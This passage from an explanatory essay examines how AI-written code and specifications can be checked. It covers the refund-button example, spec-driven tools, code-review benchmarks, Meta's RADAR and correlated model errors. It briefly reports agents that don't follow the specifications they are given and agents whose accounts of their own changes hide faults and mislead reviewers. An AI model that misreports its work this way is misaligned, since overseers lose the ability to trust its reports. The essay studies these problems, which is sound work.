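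Many security problems are hard to state for a different reason. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools detect. The double refund is one example, since the program pays out £80 without crashing. A proof could exclude it, but only after somebody had made the implicit rule explicit.

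Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes only part of the checking. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but Succinct's weakened theorem and the gaps that Gunton found support them. AI may also help write specifications, but telling whether a specification is the right one is a separate problem.

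A rough calculation shows how the remaining part could affect a team. Suppose that checking the refund button takes an hour, and that a proof replaces 40 minutes of reading code but adds ten minutes of reading the theorem, so that checking takes half an hour. If writing each button also takes ten minutes of a person's time, a team with 36 hours could finish 54 buttons instead of 31. That gain is large but smaller than the threefold rise in pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the agents keep getting faster, people's time will still limit how much the team can finish.

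Proofs may also create a temporary shortage of people who can review verified software. According to Keles, people trusted seL4 and CompCert because specialists had reviewed them at length and built other systems on them, and both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand, and the specialists can't examine it all. The Lean project reports about 250,000 installations of its editor extension, but many of those users are probably students or mathematicians. A programmer who has read code for twenty years may never have read a theorem about it, and could easily approve the specification "the output is in order" without noticing that an empty list always satisfies it.

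## Checking specifications and documentation against what people want

A program can match its specification exactly and still be wrong, because the specification doesn't describe what people want. The shop's team made this mistake when it allowed refunds only within 30 days of placing an order, although a sofa takes six weeks to arrive. The team wrote that rule itself, so somebody might remember choosing it. When an agent writes both the specification and the code, it can choose such a rule without anyone knowing it made a choice.

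### Thirty days from when?

Suppose the support manager asks for "refunds within 30 days" and an agent does everything else. The manager could mean 30 days from purchase or 30 days from delivery, which give different rules:

request date − purchase date ≤ 30

request date − delivery date ≤ 30

The agent picks the purchase date, a sensible guess because every order has one from the start. It puts the rule in a specification, writes the code, and tests it on day 30 and day 31. It then proves that the button appears exactly when the rule allows it, and the proof checker accepts the proof.

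For most orders the choice hardly matters. A customer who buys a lamp on 1 March and receives it on 3 March can return it until 31 March if the period starts at purchase, or until 2 April if it starts at delivery. But a sofa bought on the same day arrives on 12 April. If the manager meant delivery, that customer should have until 12 May to return it, yet the return button disappeared twelve days before the sofa came. More tests from the same agent wouldn't reveal this, since they would be based on the same assumption.

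On one benchmark, gaps like this one caused a large share of the faults in AI-written code. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempt 148 programming tasks, and pairs of programmers examined about 200 bugs from each model. A reader could have spotted more than four-fifths of the bugs in a plain description of what the code did. The largest group of those (43.6% to 46.7%) arose when a request left something open and the model filled the gap with a plausible assumption, such as dropping records that the user expected to keep. The benchmark was partly at fault, though, since one task asks for a log file but its tests require a particular logging function that the task never mentions.

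Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that code can be checked mechanically against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user intended, because the intention exists only informally. For the refund button, the intention is in the support manager's head, and the manager may not have thought about sofas until somebody mentions them.

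### Documents before code

Spec-driven development tries to expose such assumptions early. An AI system drafts documents in ordinary language, and a person corrects and approves them before an agent writes any code. In Kiro, Amazon's tool for this, the first document lists requirements with acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet. The second describes the design, and the third breaks the work into tasks. For the refund button, the requirements might include "GIVEN an order placed 31 days ago, WHEN the customer opens the order page, THEN no refund button appears." A manager can read that line and correct it at this stage.

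The manager first has to find the line, and these tools can produce a lot of text to search. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three of them in September 2025 and described the results in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025). Kiro produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria when asked to fix a small bug. GitHub's Spec Kit, used on a medium-sized feature, produced many files in Markdown, a simple text format, that repeated each other and the existing code. Böckeler thought that ordinary AI-assisted coding could have delivered the feature in the time it took to run the tool and review its documents, and concluded, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files." The agents also didn't always follow the documents.

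These are one expert's impressions of early versions, but later accounts from practitioners are similar. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed Reddit discussions and public code. Most of the interviewees who used the tools read specifications only in part, or asked another agent to review them. Some of the tool makers read every specification in full, as did a few users, typically in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together.

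The public record also shows little human review. In 266 popular and active repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. People may still have read the files without commenting, or discussed them in a meeting.

Whether the extra documents are worth producing is uncertain. Most of the practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months. One team that compared the two ways of working reported on Reddit that the spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't show that the code was any better.

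Part of the benefit of a specification may come from drafting it. Several practitioners said that correcting an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't decided. If so, a person who approves the documents unread loses that part of the benefit and still pays for the tokens. A similar problem appeared in a course for third-year undergraduates in Japan, where agents generated documents and code at every phase. The students got more done but tended to carry on without fully understanding the code, according to *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026).

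Most practitioners who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves didn't describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, but it is some reason to give the manager the one page of criteria and leave the design and task documents to the agents.

### Asking about the cases that differ

Acceptance criteria in prose can still be ambiguous, and a machine can't check code against them directly. Intent formalisation automatically translates a person's informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. In *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), these range from a handful of tests to a complete specification in logic, so a team can choose how much precision a job deserves. The hard part is validating the result, since only the user can say whether it is right. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn as much as possible from each question they put to the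 user.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, asks the user about specific examples. It has a model write several versions of the code, then looks for inputs on which the versions give different results. For the refund button, it might ask whether the button should appear on 20 April for a sofa bought on 1 March and delivered on 12 April. The manager can answer in seconds without reading any code or logic, and TiCoder then discards every version that gives the other answer. The lamp would usually be a poor example, because the two rules give different results for it on only two days.

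In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code when they used TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and generating enough versions of a large system to find where they disagree would take a lot of computation.

The method also works only if the versions disagree. If the model assumes purchase every time, the question about the sofa never comes up. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a shared mistake. A model wrote 30 specifications for one small task. Only five were right, and eight had the same wrong meaning, so choosing the most common meaning would have selected the mistake.

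They make the model express the request in two artificial languages with building blocks so different that it can't copy the structure of one answer into the other. A solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) must then prove that the two results mean the same thing before the system accepts either. On the harder of two benchmarks, the system accepted a specification for only 8.8% of tasks, whereas voting accepted one for 48.8%. But the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 13% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones.

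Disagreement between the two artificial languages can be useful too. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but didn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. When the model wrote specifications directly, the answer for that case was yes in 13 of the 22 valid ones and clearly no in only two. In one of the artificial languages, the answer was no in eight out of ten, and in the other it was yes in all ten. Neither answer is wrong, so the conflict revealed a decision for the user to make.

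An agent can also ask developers what they want. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), an agent could ask questions, with a limit of three or ten, before a model wrote each of 189 formal specifications. The best combination of models got 65.6% of them right, 12 more (6.3 percentage points) than without questions. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and wrote the specifications, it did worse than without questions. Another AI system played the developer and could see the correct specification, so its answers should have been about as good as possible. The models evidently lost some of what they had learned from the answers when they turned it into logic.

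Yuan and colleagues' system questions the user after the code is written. It translates the code into structured English, compares this with the request and asks about passages that may not match. In tests with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on two benchmarks, it raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. Those figures come from simulated users who had the reference solution. In a trial with eight real people, half of them not programmers, the final pass rate fell between the simulated results for the two models, which is encouraging, though the trial was small.

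Answering the questions also takes attention. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 0.22 questions per line on the general programming tasks. At that rate, pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied would raise roughly 600 questions per developer per month, or nearly 30 every working day. Most everyday changes probably leave less open than a benchmark task does, and DeepSeek asked fewer than half as many questions. But more than half of the questions led to a correction in the code, so a team that skipped them to save time would miss real faults.

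### Trying a specification on broken code

Users have limited time, so it helps to find weak specifications before showing them to anyone. A specification can be too strict and reject good programs, or too loose and accept bad ones. Researchers call these faults unsoundness and incompleteness, but disagree about which is which. A tool can find loose specifications by making many broken versions of working code, each with a small change, and checking whether the specification rejects them. For the refund button, it might change 30 to 31 or remove the date check. A specification that says only "a refund never exceeds the payment" would accept both broken versions.

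In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked models to write postconditions, which state what must be true when a function finishes. They used 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, with about 24 broken versions of each.

| Model | Postconditions hold for the working code | They also reject every broken version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |

Two-thirds of Claude's postconditions that held for the working code missed at least one fault. Most of the gaps that Zhang and Zhai examined concerned the value a function returns, often just a single number. Rejecting every broken version is a demanding standard. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) instead counts broken versions one by one, and finds that an automatic verifier caught over three-quarters of them when given a sound AI-written contract.

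Stronger models write faithful specifications more often. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked models to write specifications for 581 programming contest problems. They tested each specification on the contests' own tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. When an AI judge read the specifications instead of running them, it missed 26% of the failures. The best models have improved since, so today's failure rates are probably lower.

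People find this hard too. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), human-written specifications passed a similar screening for 30.5% of problems, and the pooled output of several models passed for 36.0%, mostly on different problems. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automatic check showed that an empty list always satisfied it, the same flaw as in the first attempt at specifying a sort.

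However, the broken-code test uses the existing code as the standard of correctness. If the agent's refund code counts from purchase, the test classes a version that counts from delivery as broken and gives a specification full marks for rejecting it, even if people wanted the count to start at delivery. The contest problems avoid this only because the people who set them had already decided what they wanted.

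### Translating it back

Most support managers can't read formal specifications, but a model can translate them back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models for this. The first gets the specification without the original request and describes what it guarantees. The second compares that description with the request and reports any difference. The first model doesn't get the request because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the specification even if it isn't there.

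They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. A third of the specifications were harmless rewrites that a good judge should accept, so a model couldn't score well just by detecting edits. The score averages the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones caught. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, and the two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. About half of that gain came from better instructions, which helped the single model almost as much. The strongest judge they tried, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored above 91% alone. Once it had the same instructions, the translation step added almost nothing, so the method may matter less as models improve.

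For the refund button, the translation would read something like "the customer can get a refund up to 30 days after the purchase date". A careful judge might object that the request never mentioned purchase, but it couldn't determine which date the manager meant. If the manager has already approved an AI-drafted requirements document that says "30 days from purchase" on page four, the translation matches the document even if the manager meant a different date. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as necessary but not sufficient.

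Even a published benchmark can contain faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues read the specifications in their vericoding benchmark by hand and, according to Amster and colleagues, found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the original task.

### Documentation that nobody wrote

The same risk affects the comments, manuals and change descriptions that people rely on later. The best count of AI-era documents covers specifications. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories in July 2026, 92% of them first saved that year. One account that automatically generates apps owns nearly a fifth of the repositories. The count excludes code comments, change descriptions and everything inside private companies, so it gives little indication of the total volume of AI-written documentation. It also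 doesn't separate AI-written files from human ones, although agents drafted most of the specifications that the interviewees described.

Active projects have less to read than the total suggests. A typical repository had 19 specifications of 673 words each, not counting one popular tool's archive of past changes. That is about 13,000 words, or perhaps an hour's reading. Keeping the specifications accurate is more work. An AI judge found implementation detail in 77.6% of a sample of the files, and three-quarters of those files named particular functions, classes, file paths or library versions, which programmers frequently rename and replace. Interviewees complained that code changed while its specification stayed the same. If the shop later switches to counting from delivery but the specification still has it counting from purchase, the next agent to read it may change the code back.

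Agents do misread documents this way. Spec Kit's research step produced accurate notes on the existing classes (units of code) in Böckeler's project. The agent then mistook the notes for a new specification and wrote all the classes again.

Amster and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason to distrust an agent's account of its own work. When they gave the translating model the request first, its descriptions hid more of the faults, and the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications. An agent writing a change description has normally just read the request too, so it may describe the refund button the manager asked for instead of the one in the code, and mislead readers, including an AI reviewer. The experiment used formal specifications, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary change descriptions. Such a description might still be better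 than what people wrote before, since most developers in the Microsoft study Houck recalls didn't always write a detailed one.

Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by using fixed rules to generate most of their English text from the code, so the text has to mention the purchase date if the code uses it. The result is stilted, but it can't make the code sound better than it is. Describing a call to an outside library still requires a model's help, and judging whether the call does what the user wants often takes knowledge of the library.

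### Who can answer the question

Many engineers would say that validation will always need people who know the customers and the consequences of a mistake. The sofa example supports this view, because nobody can work out from the phrase "within 30 days" that sofas take six weeks, or whether the shop would rather lose some money on returns or lose some customers. The interviewees who added most to their specifications often supplied this kind of information, such as domain rules and team conventions that the agent couldn't infer. In the experiments with simulated users, anyone who asked could always get the right answer, but a real support manager may not have one yet, or may disagree with the finance department.

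Others expect AI to draw this knowledge out of people by asking good questions or building something for them to try. Some of the practitioners in Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues' study started with a prototype when they had only a vague idea, and found out what they wanted by using it. Agents can build prototypes so quickly that the shop could have both versions of the refund button by lunchtime. Trying a button takes less patience than reading 16 acceptance criteria, but it shows only the cases that somebody tries. A manager who tests it on an order from this morning will be satisfied with either version. To show the difference, the agent would have to include an order for a sofa that was delivered late, which requires recognizing that delivery dates might matter. Models with broad knowledge of shops may well include such an order, but they are less likely to test for a rule that only this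 shop has.

The second view seems right about how the checking will happen, though the first seems right about where the answers come from. Good questions and prototypes can save people most of the reading, and the person who answers doesn't need to be a programmer. For the refund button, the most useful checker is probably the support manager, who can't read the code but has spent years talking by phone with customers waiting for sofas.

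## How much of the checking AI can do

Even when a support manager decides what the shop wants, somebody still has to check the code for mistakes, and an AI reviewer can do that at any hour. If it could check code as well as a skilled person, and as cheaply as agents write it, that would cast serious doubt on both the premise about costs and the one about the need for people.

Running an AI reviewer is already cheap. In tests published in October 2026, the best one cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes per pull request. Checking a change can also take less computing than writing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer at OpenAI caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. The harder questions are how much an AI reviewer misses, how much of people's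 time its comments take, and whether a person would catch what it missed.

### Bugs that people had confirmed

Many older benchmarks compared an AI's comments with those of human reviewers, so an AI lost marks for finding a bug that the humans overlooked. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, which instead tests whether an AI reviewer finds a bug that people confirmed and fixed.

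For bugs caught before merging, the researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, searched old review discussions for comments that pointed out a bug and led the author to fix it. For bugs found after merging, they started from the later fix and looked up which earlier pull request had last changed the repaired lines. That method can identify the wrong pull request, so they had an AI model discard the doubtful cases. They collected 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, split evenly between the two kinds of bug, and another 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. They examined a sample of 40 bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable from the information available.

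Each AI reviewer received the code as it stood at the time, along with the pull request's title and description, but nobody told it there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether any of the first five described the known bug. The score is the reviewer's recall, the share of real defects it finds. The table shows results for five models on the open-source tasks.

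| Model | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |

Opus 4.6 missed 52% of the bugs, and Opus 5, released about five months later, missed 28%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best AI reviewers probably miss fewer now.

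The AI reviewer's most impressive result was catching 64.2% of the bugs found after merging, because many of them had already passed a human review. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

Yang and colleagues add that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. They drew half the benchmark's tasks from bugs that reviewers had caught, so the 50% reflects that choice and doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so both people and AI might catch a smaller share of all the bugs in a project.

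Results fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program to find the rest. That difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the public code, or even the fixes, may also have been in the models' training data, which can't be true of the private code. The private results are therefore the better guide for a company that keeps its code private, although they come from a single company.

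When AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. Across six leading models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. In a few cases, the programmer's own explanation misled them. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the programmer explained in both a code comment and the pull request description what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it.

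Bugs were also harder to find in large changes and in changes that mixed several file types. This is a problem because pull requests have been getting longer as agents write more of them.

### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless. CRBugBench has only one known bug per task, so its scores can't show whether a reviewer's other comments were valuable or wrong. Opus 5 made about six comments per review. If a programmer needs five minutes to check each one, that takes half an hour, half the time a person took to check the refund button in the earlier example. Comments on ordinary pull requests are also more likely to be false alarms, because many of those pull requests contain no bugs, while every task in the benchmark contained a bug.

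Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of looking into it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm,

where P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose an early warning of a real bug saves an hour, looking into any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm costs another five minutes in distraction. If half the comments are right, each is worth 30 − 5 − 2.5 = 22.5 minutes. If only one in ten is right, each is worth 6 − 5 − 4.5 = −3.5 minutes, and the team would be better off without the reviewer. With these costs, the break-even point is about 15%.

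OpenAI let its AI code reviewer miss slightly more problems in order to raise fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers would bypass a noisy tool. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that the company's coding agent had written alone, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of its comments did.

AI review has had less success in public projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's length and complexity more than human suggestions did.

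None of these percentages measures the share of comments that were right, because developers can ignore valid warnings or accept bad suggestions. OpenAI also has an interest in its own product. Experts don't fully agree on what a good comment is. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experienced developers each labelled the same 60 AI reviews, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

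### How Meta approves changes without a reviewer

Meta lets AI review approve a change only when it already has other reasons to think the change is safe. Over a year, the number of lines in a typical change its engineers merged rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. If both figures describe the same developers, each was producing about three times as much code as before. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

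Meta's answer was RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Most changes have to pass four kinds of check before it approves them.

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR looks at who or what wrote the change. A RACER task qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. Each task also has a daily limit. A human author needs an eligible role and a team that is on call for problems. RADAR excludes open-source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.
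2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. For RACER tasks with a good record, the safest 50% do.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security holes. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person. Otherwise the model needs a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 to approve it.
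4. **Deterministic checks.** These follow fixed rules and don't depend on a model's judgement. For human-written changes, for example, automated builds and tests must be in an acceptable state, and certain files and phrases disqualify a change.

Some mechanical edits skip the risk score and the AI review because engineers have already approved the rule that produces them. After approval, an AI-written change waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge a change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets a stricter standard, it needs no human review.

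RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study, handling up to 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

Those rates don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it chooses changes that were unlikely to cause problems anyway. The risk score alone can separate safe changes from dangerous ones very well. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a setting that flags 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% cause only 40% of the incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. RADAR adds many other filters to that score, so it could have a very low incident rate even if its AI review contributed nothing.

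The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, not only those it merged. Some of the others may never have reached the main code, where they could have caused an incident. A fair test would take changes that passed the eligibility rules and the risk score, then randomly send half to RADAR and half to human reviewers. Meta didn't assign changes at random, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge.

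The paper's speed figures have the same problem. The median time in review was 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes, but easy changes would probably have been quicker anyway. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

RADAR shows that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of routine changes without waiting for a reviewer and have few incidents. For such changes, the premise that people must do the checking looks weak. But the share of reviewers' time saved may be much smaller than the share of changes automated. Suppose 40 of every 100 changes qualify and would have taken a person ten minutes each, while the other 60 are more difficult and take an hour each. Automating the 40 saves 400 of 4,000 minutes, so reviewers have 40% fewer changes to read but save only 10% of their time.

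### What happens when people read the AI's review first

One approach to changes that still need a person is to have the AI review them first and let the person build on its comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted defects in small programs and analysed 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developers had no help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted defect, and the researchers told them an AI had written it.

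Developers without help found a median of 50% of the planted defects, and ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% on average. If developers had searched just as hard after reading those reviews, and had missed defects independently of ChatGPT, they should have ended up with roughly 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). They ended up with a median of 50%, the same as without the AI.

The developers assisted by ChatGPT reported more problems, an average of 11.8 instead of 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. These developers tended to stay close to the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Together, the unaided reviews had comments on 484 different lines, and the assisted reviews on only 371. The assisted developers didn't save time either. Even those who started from the complete list took about as long as the unaided ones, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

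GPT-4 was far weaker than current models, so the 42% is out of date. Developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it and usually reported every planted defect, which suggests that a better AI review leads to a better final review. But people may still tend to look where the AI has already looked. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the person has finished. That would keep the two searches separate, but it would take the reviewer as long as a review without AI.

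In real projects, many people seem to do even less searching of their own. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. When an agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually took over the inspection and posted a summary of the change, and a person replied with one short comment. One person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged.

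In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to reach a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code, and in those that moved quickly to agents it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. It didn't change significantly in a third group, which had used earlier, simpler AI reviewers on 91% of its pull requests. However, dividing by the number of lines makes reviews of long changes look faster, and reviews with agents tended to involve longer changes. If a change of 500 lines and one of 1,000 both wait two days, the longer one counts as twice as efficient.

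The study found no matching improvement in the quality of review, but its measure of quality is weak. The researchers counted warning signs, such as a wait of more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Between 78% and 94% of pull requests had at least one sign when generative AI took part in the review, compared with 69% to 76% when only people did. Most of that difference comes from the repeated-reviewer sign, which an AI that reviews everything will trigger automatically. The study therefore can't show whether more defects got through review.

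### Shared blind spots

Having both a person and an AI review code is worthwhile only if the person catches defects the AI misses. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 defects, of which the AI misses 30 and the person misses 40. If their misses are independent, the person misses 40% of the AI's 30, so both miss 12 defects. But the defects an AI misses may also be harder for people to find. If the person misses 80% of the AI's 30, both miss 24.

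The human finds 60% of all the defects in both cases, but the AI missed 18 of those defects in the first case and only six in the second. If the review takes the same time in both cases, each additional defect takes three times as long to find in the second. Catalini and colleagues assumed that an AI checker shares a damaging number of blind spots with the agent whose work it checks. Measurements of how errors overlap can test whether that assumption is reasonable.

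Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that works for any two checkers:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each checker misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0, the misses are independent and only the first term remains. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, the share missed by both is 12% at ρ = 0 and 24% when ρ is about 0.53.

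CRBugBench's results allow a rough estimate of ρ for people and AI. Opus 5 missed 28.1% of the bugs and human reviewers missed 50%. If those misses were independent, both would have missed 14.1% of the bugs. They actually both missed 17.9%, which makes ρ about 0.17. Their misses therefore overlapped somewhat, but much less than in the 24-defect example. The estimate depends on the benchmark's even split between the two kinds of bug. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, so the real overlap is probably larger.

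Gorbett and colleagues measured how much the judgements of 15 AI models overlapped, in pairs, when the models judged whether statements were true or false. They read the judgements from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers. In one set of internal readings, the correlation (ρ) was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If one model missed 30% of defects and the other 40%, both would miss 20.1% of defects at the same-family correlation and 17.8% at the different-family one. Switching to another company's model would then catch only about two more defects in every 100. In their data, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families, but rose slightly with another way of reading the models. The models judged statements rather than pull requests, so the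 numbers may differ for code.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that pairs of models had both got wrong, and found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. A company that upgrades both its coding agent and its AI reviewer may therefore see fewer defects overall, but the reviewer could miss a larger share of those that remain.

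In a direct test on code review, adding more AI reviewers helped little. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three separate reviews into one list. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in a single review, and 60.8% when the agent merged three of its reviews. Merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8%, so variety didn't help. Both merged versions cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. If the three different models had missed bugs independently, at least one of them would have found about 92%. Shared blind spots don't explain all of the shortfall, because the merging agent also threw findings away. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive review raised the share of bugs it found to 62.7%, at about the same cost as its original single review.

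AI models also make the same mistakes as one another when they write code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, then chose each answer by a vote among several solutions. Voting among five solutions raised the success rate from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and the share dropped below 30% when all the solutions came from one model.

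Programs written separately can still share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents. Out of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two versions fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. In the most common mistake, many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. The same error appeared in versions written in different programming languages and by different companies' agents.

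Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad version, which the other two could outvote. When at least two of the three made the mistake with the circle, voting couldn't correct it, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

A second checker is therefore more useful if it works differently from the first, for example by running the code or using a machine-checked proof. But AI reviewers in CRBugBench ran code in only about 8% of their turns. In a task from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 ran the changed code on archived web pages and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages. Other models had missed the bug.

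Human reviewers did worse than the AI reviewers on severe bugs and reliability problems, but their odds of catching a maintainability problem, one that makes the code harder to change later, were about 2.7 times as high. Yang and colleagues would let AI work without human supervision only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. For other changes, they recommend that an accountable person make the final decision, using the AI's findings as one source of evidence.

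## When it pays to leave code unchecked

Checking code takes someone's time even when an AI reviewer does most of the reading, and for some changes that time is worth more than preventing the mistakes. The premise that unchecked output is worth little or is risky to use is therefore true of only some code, and a short calculation shows which.

### When a check pays for itself

A check pays when

p × d × L > c,

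where p is the chance that a change contains a defect, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss the defect would cause if it escaped, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a piece of code has a 5% chance of containing a defect, and a check that would catch the defect 60% of the time costs $50, or half an hour of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. The check then prevents a loss 3% of the time, so it breaks even when an escaped defect would cost about $1,670. It saves an average of only $15 if the defect would cost $500, but $1,500 if the defect would cost $50,000.

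Unchecked work can still be valuable. If a failure loses the shop $500, an unchecked change loses it $25 on average, so a change worth $400 is worth $375 without review. Catalini et al. and Demirer et al. both assume that unreviewed work is worth nothing, which is much too low for code like this.

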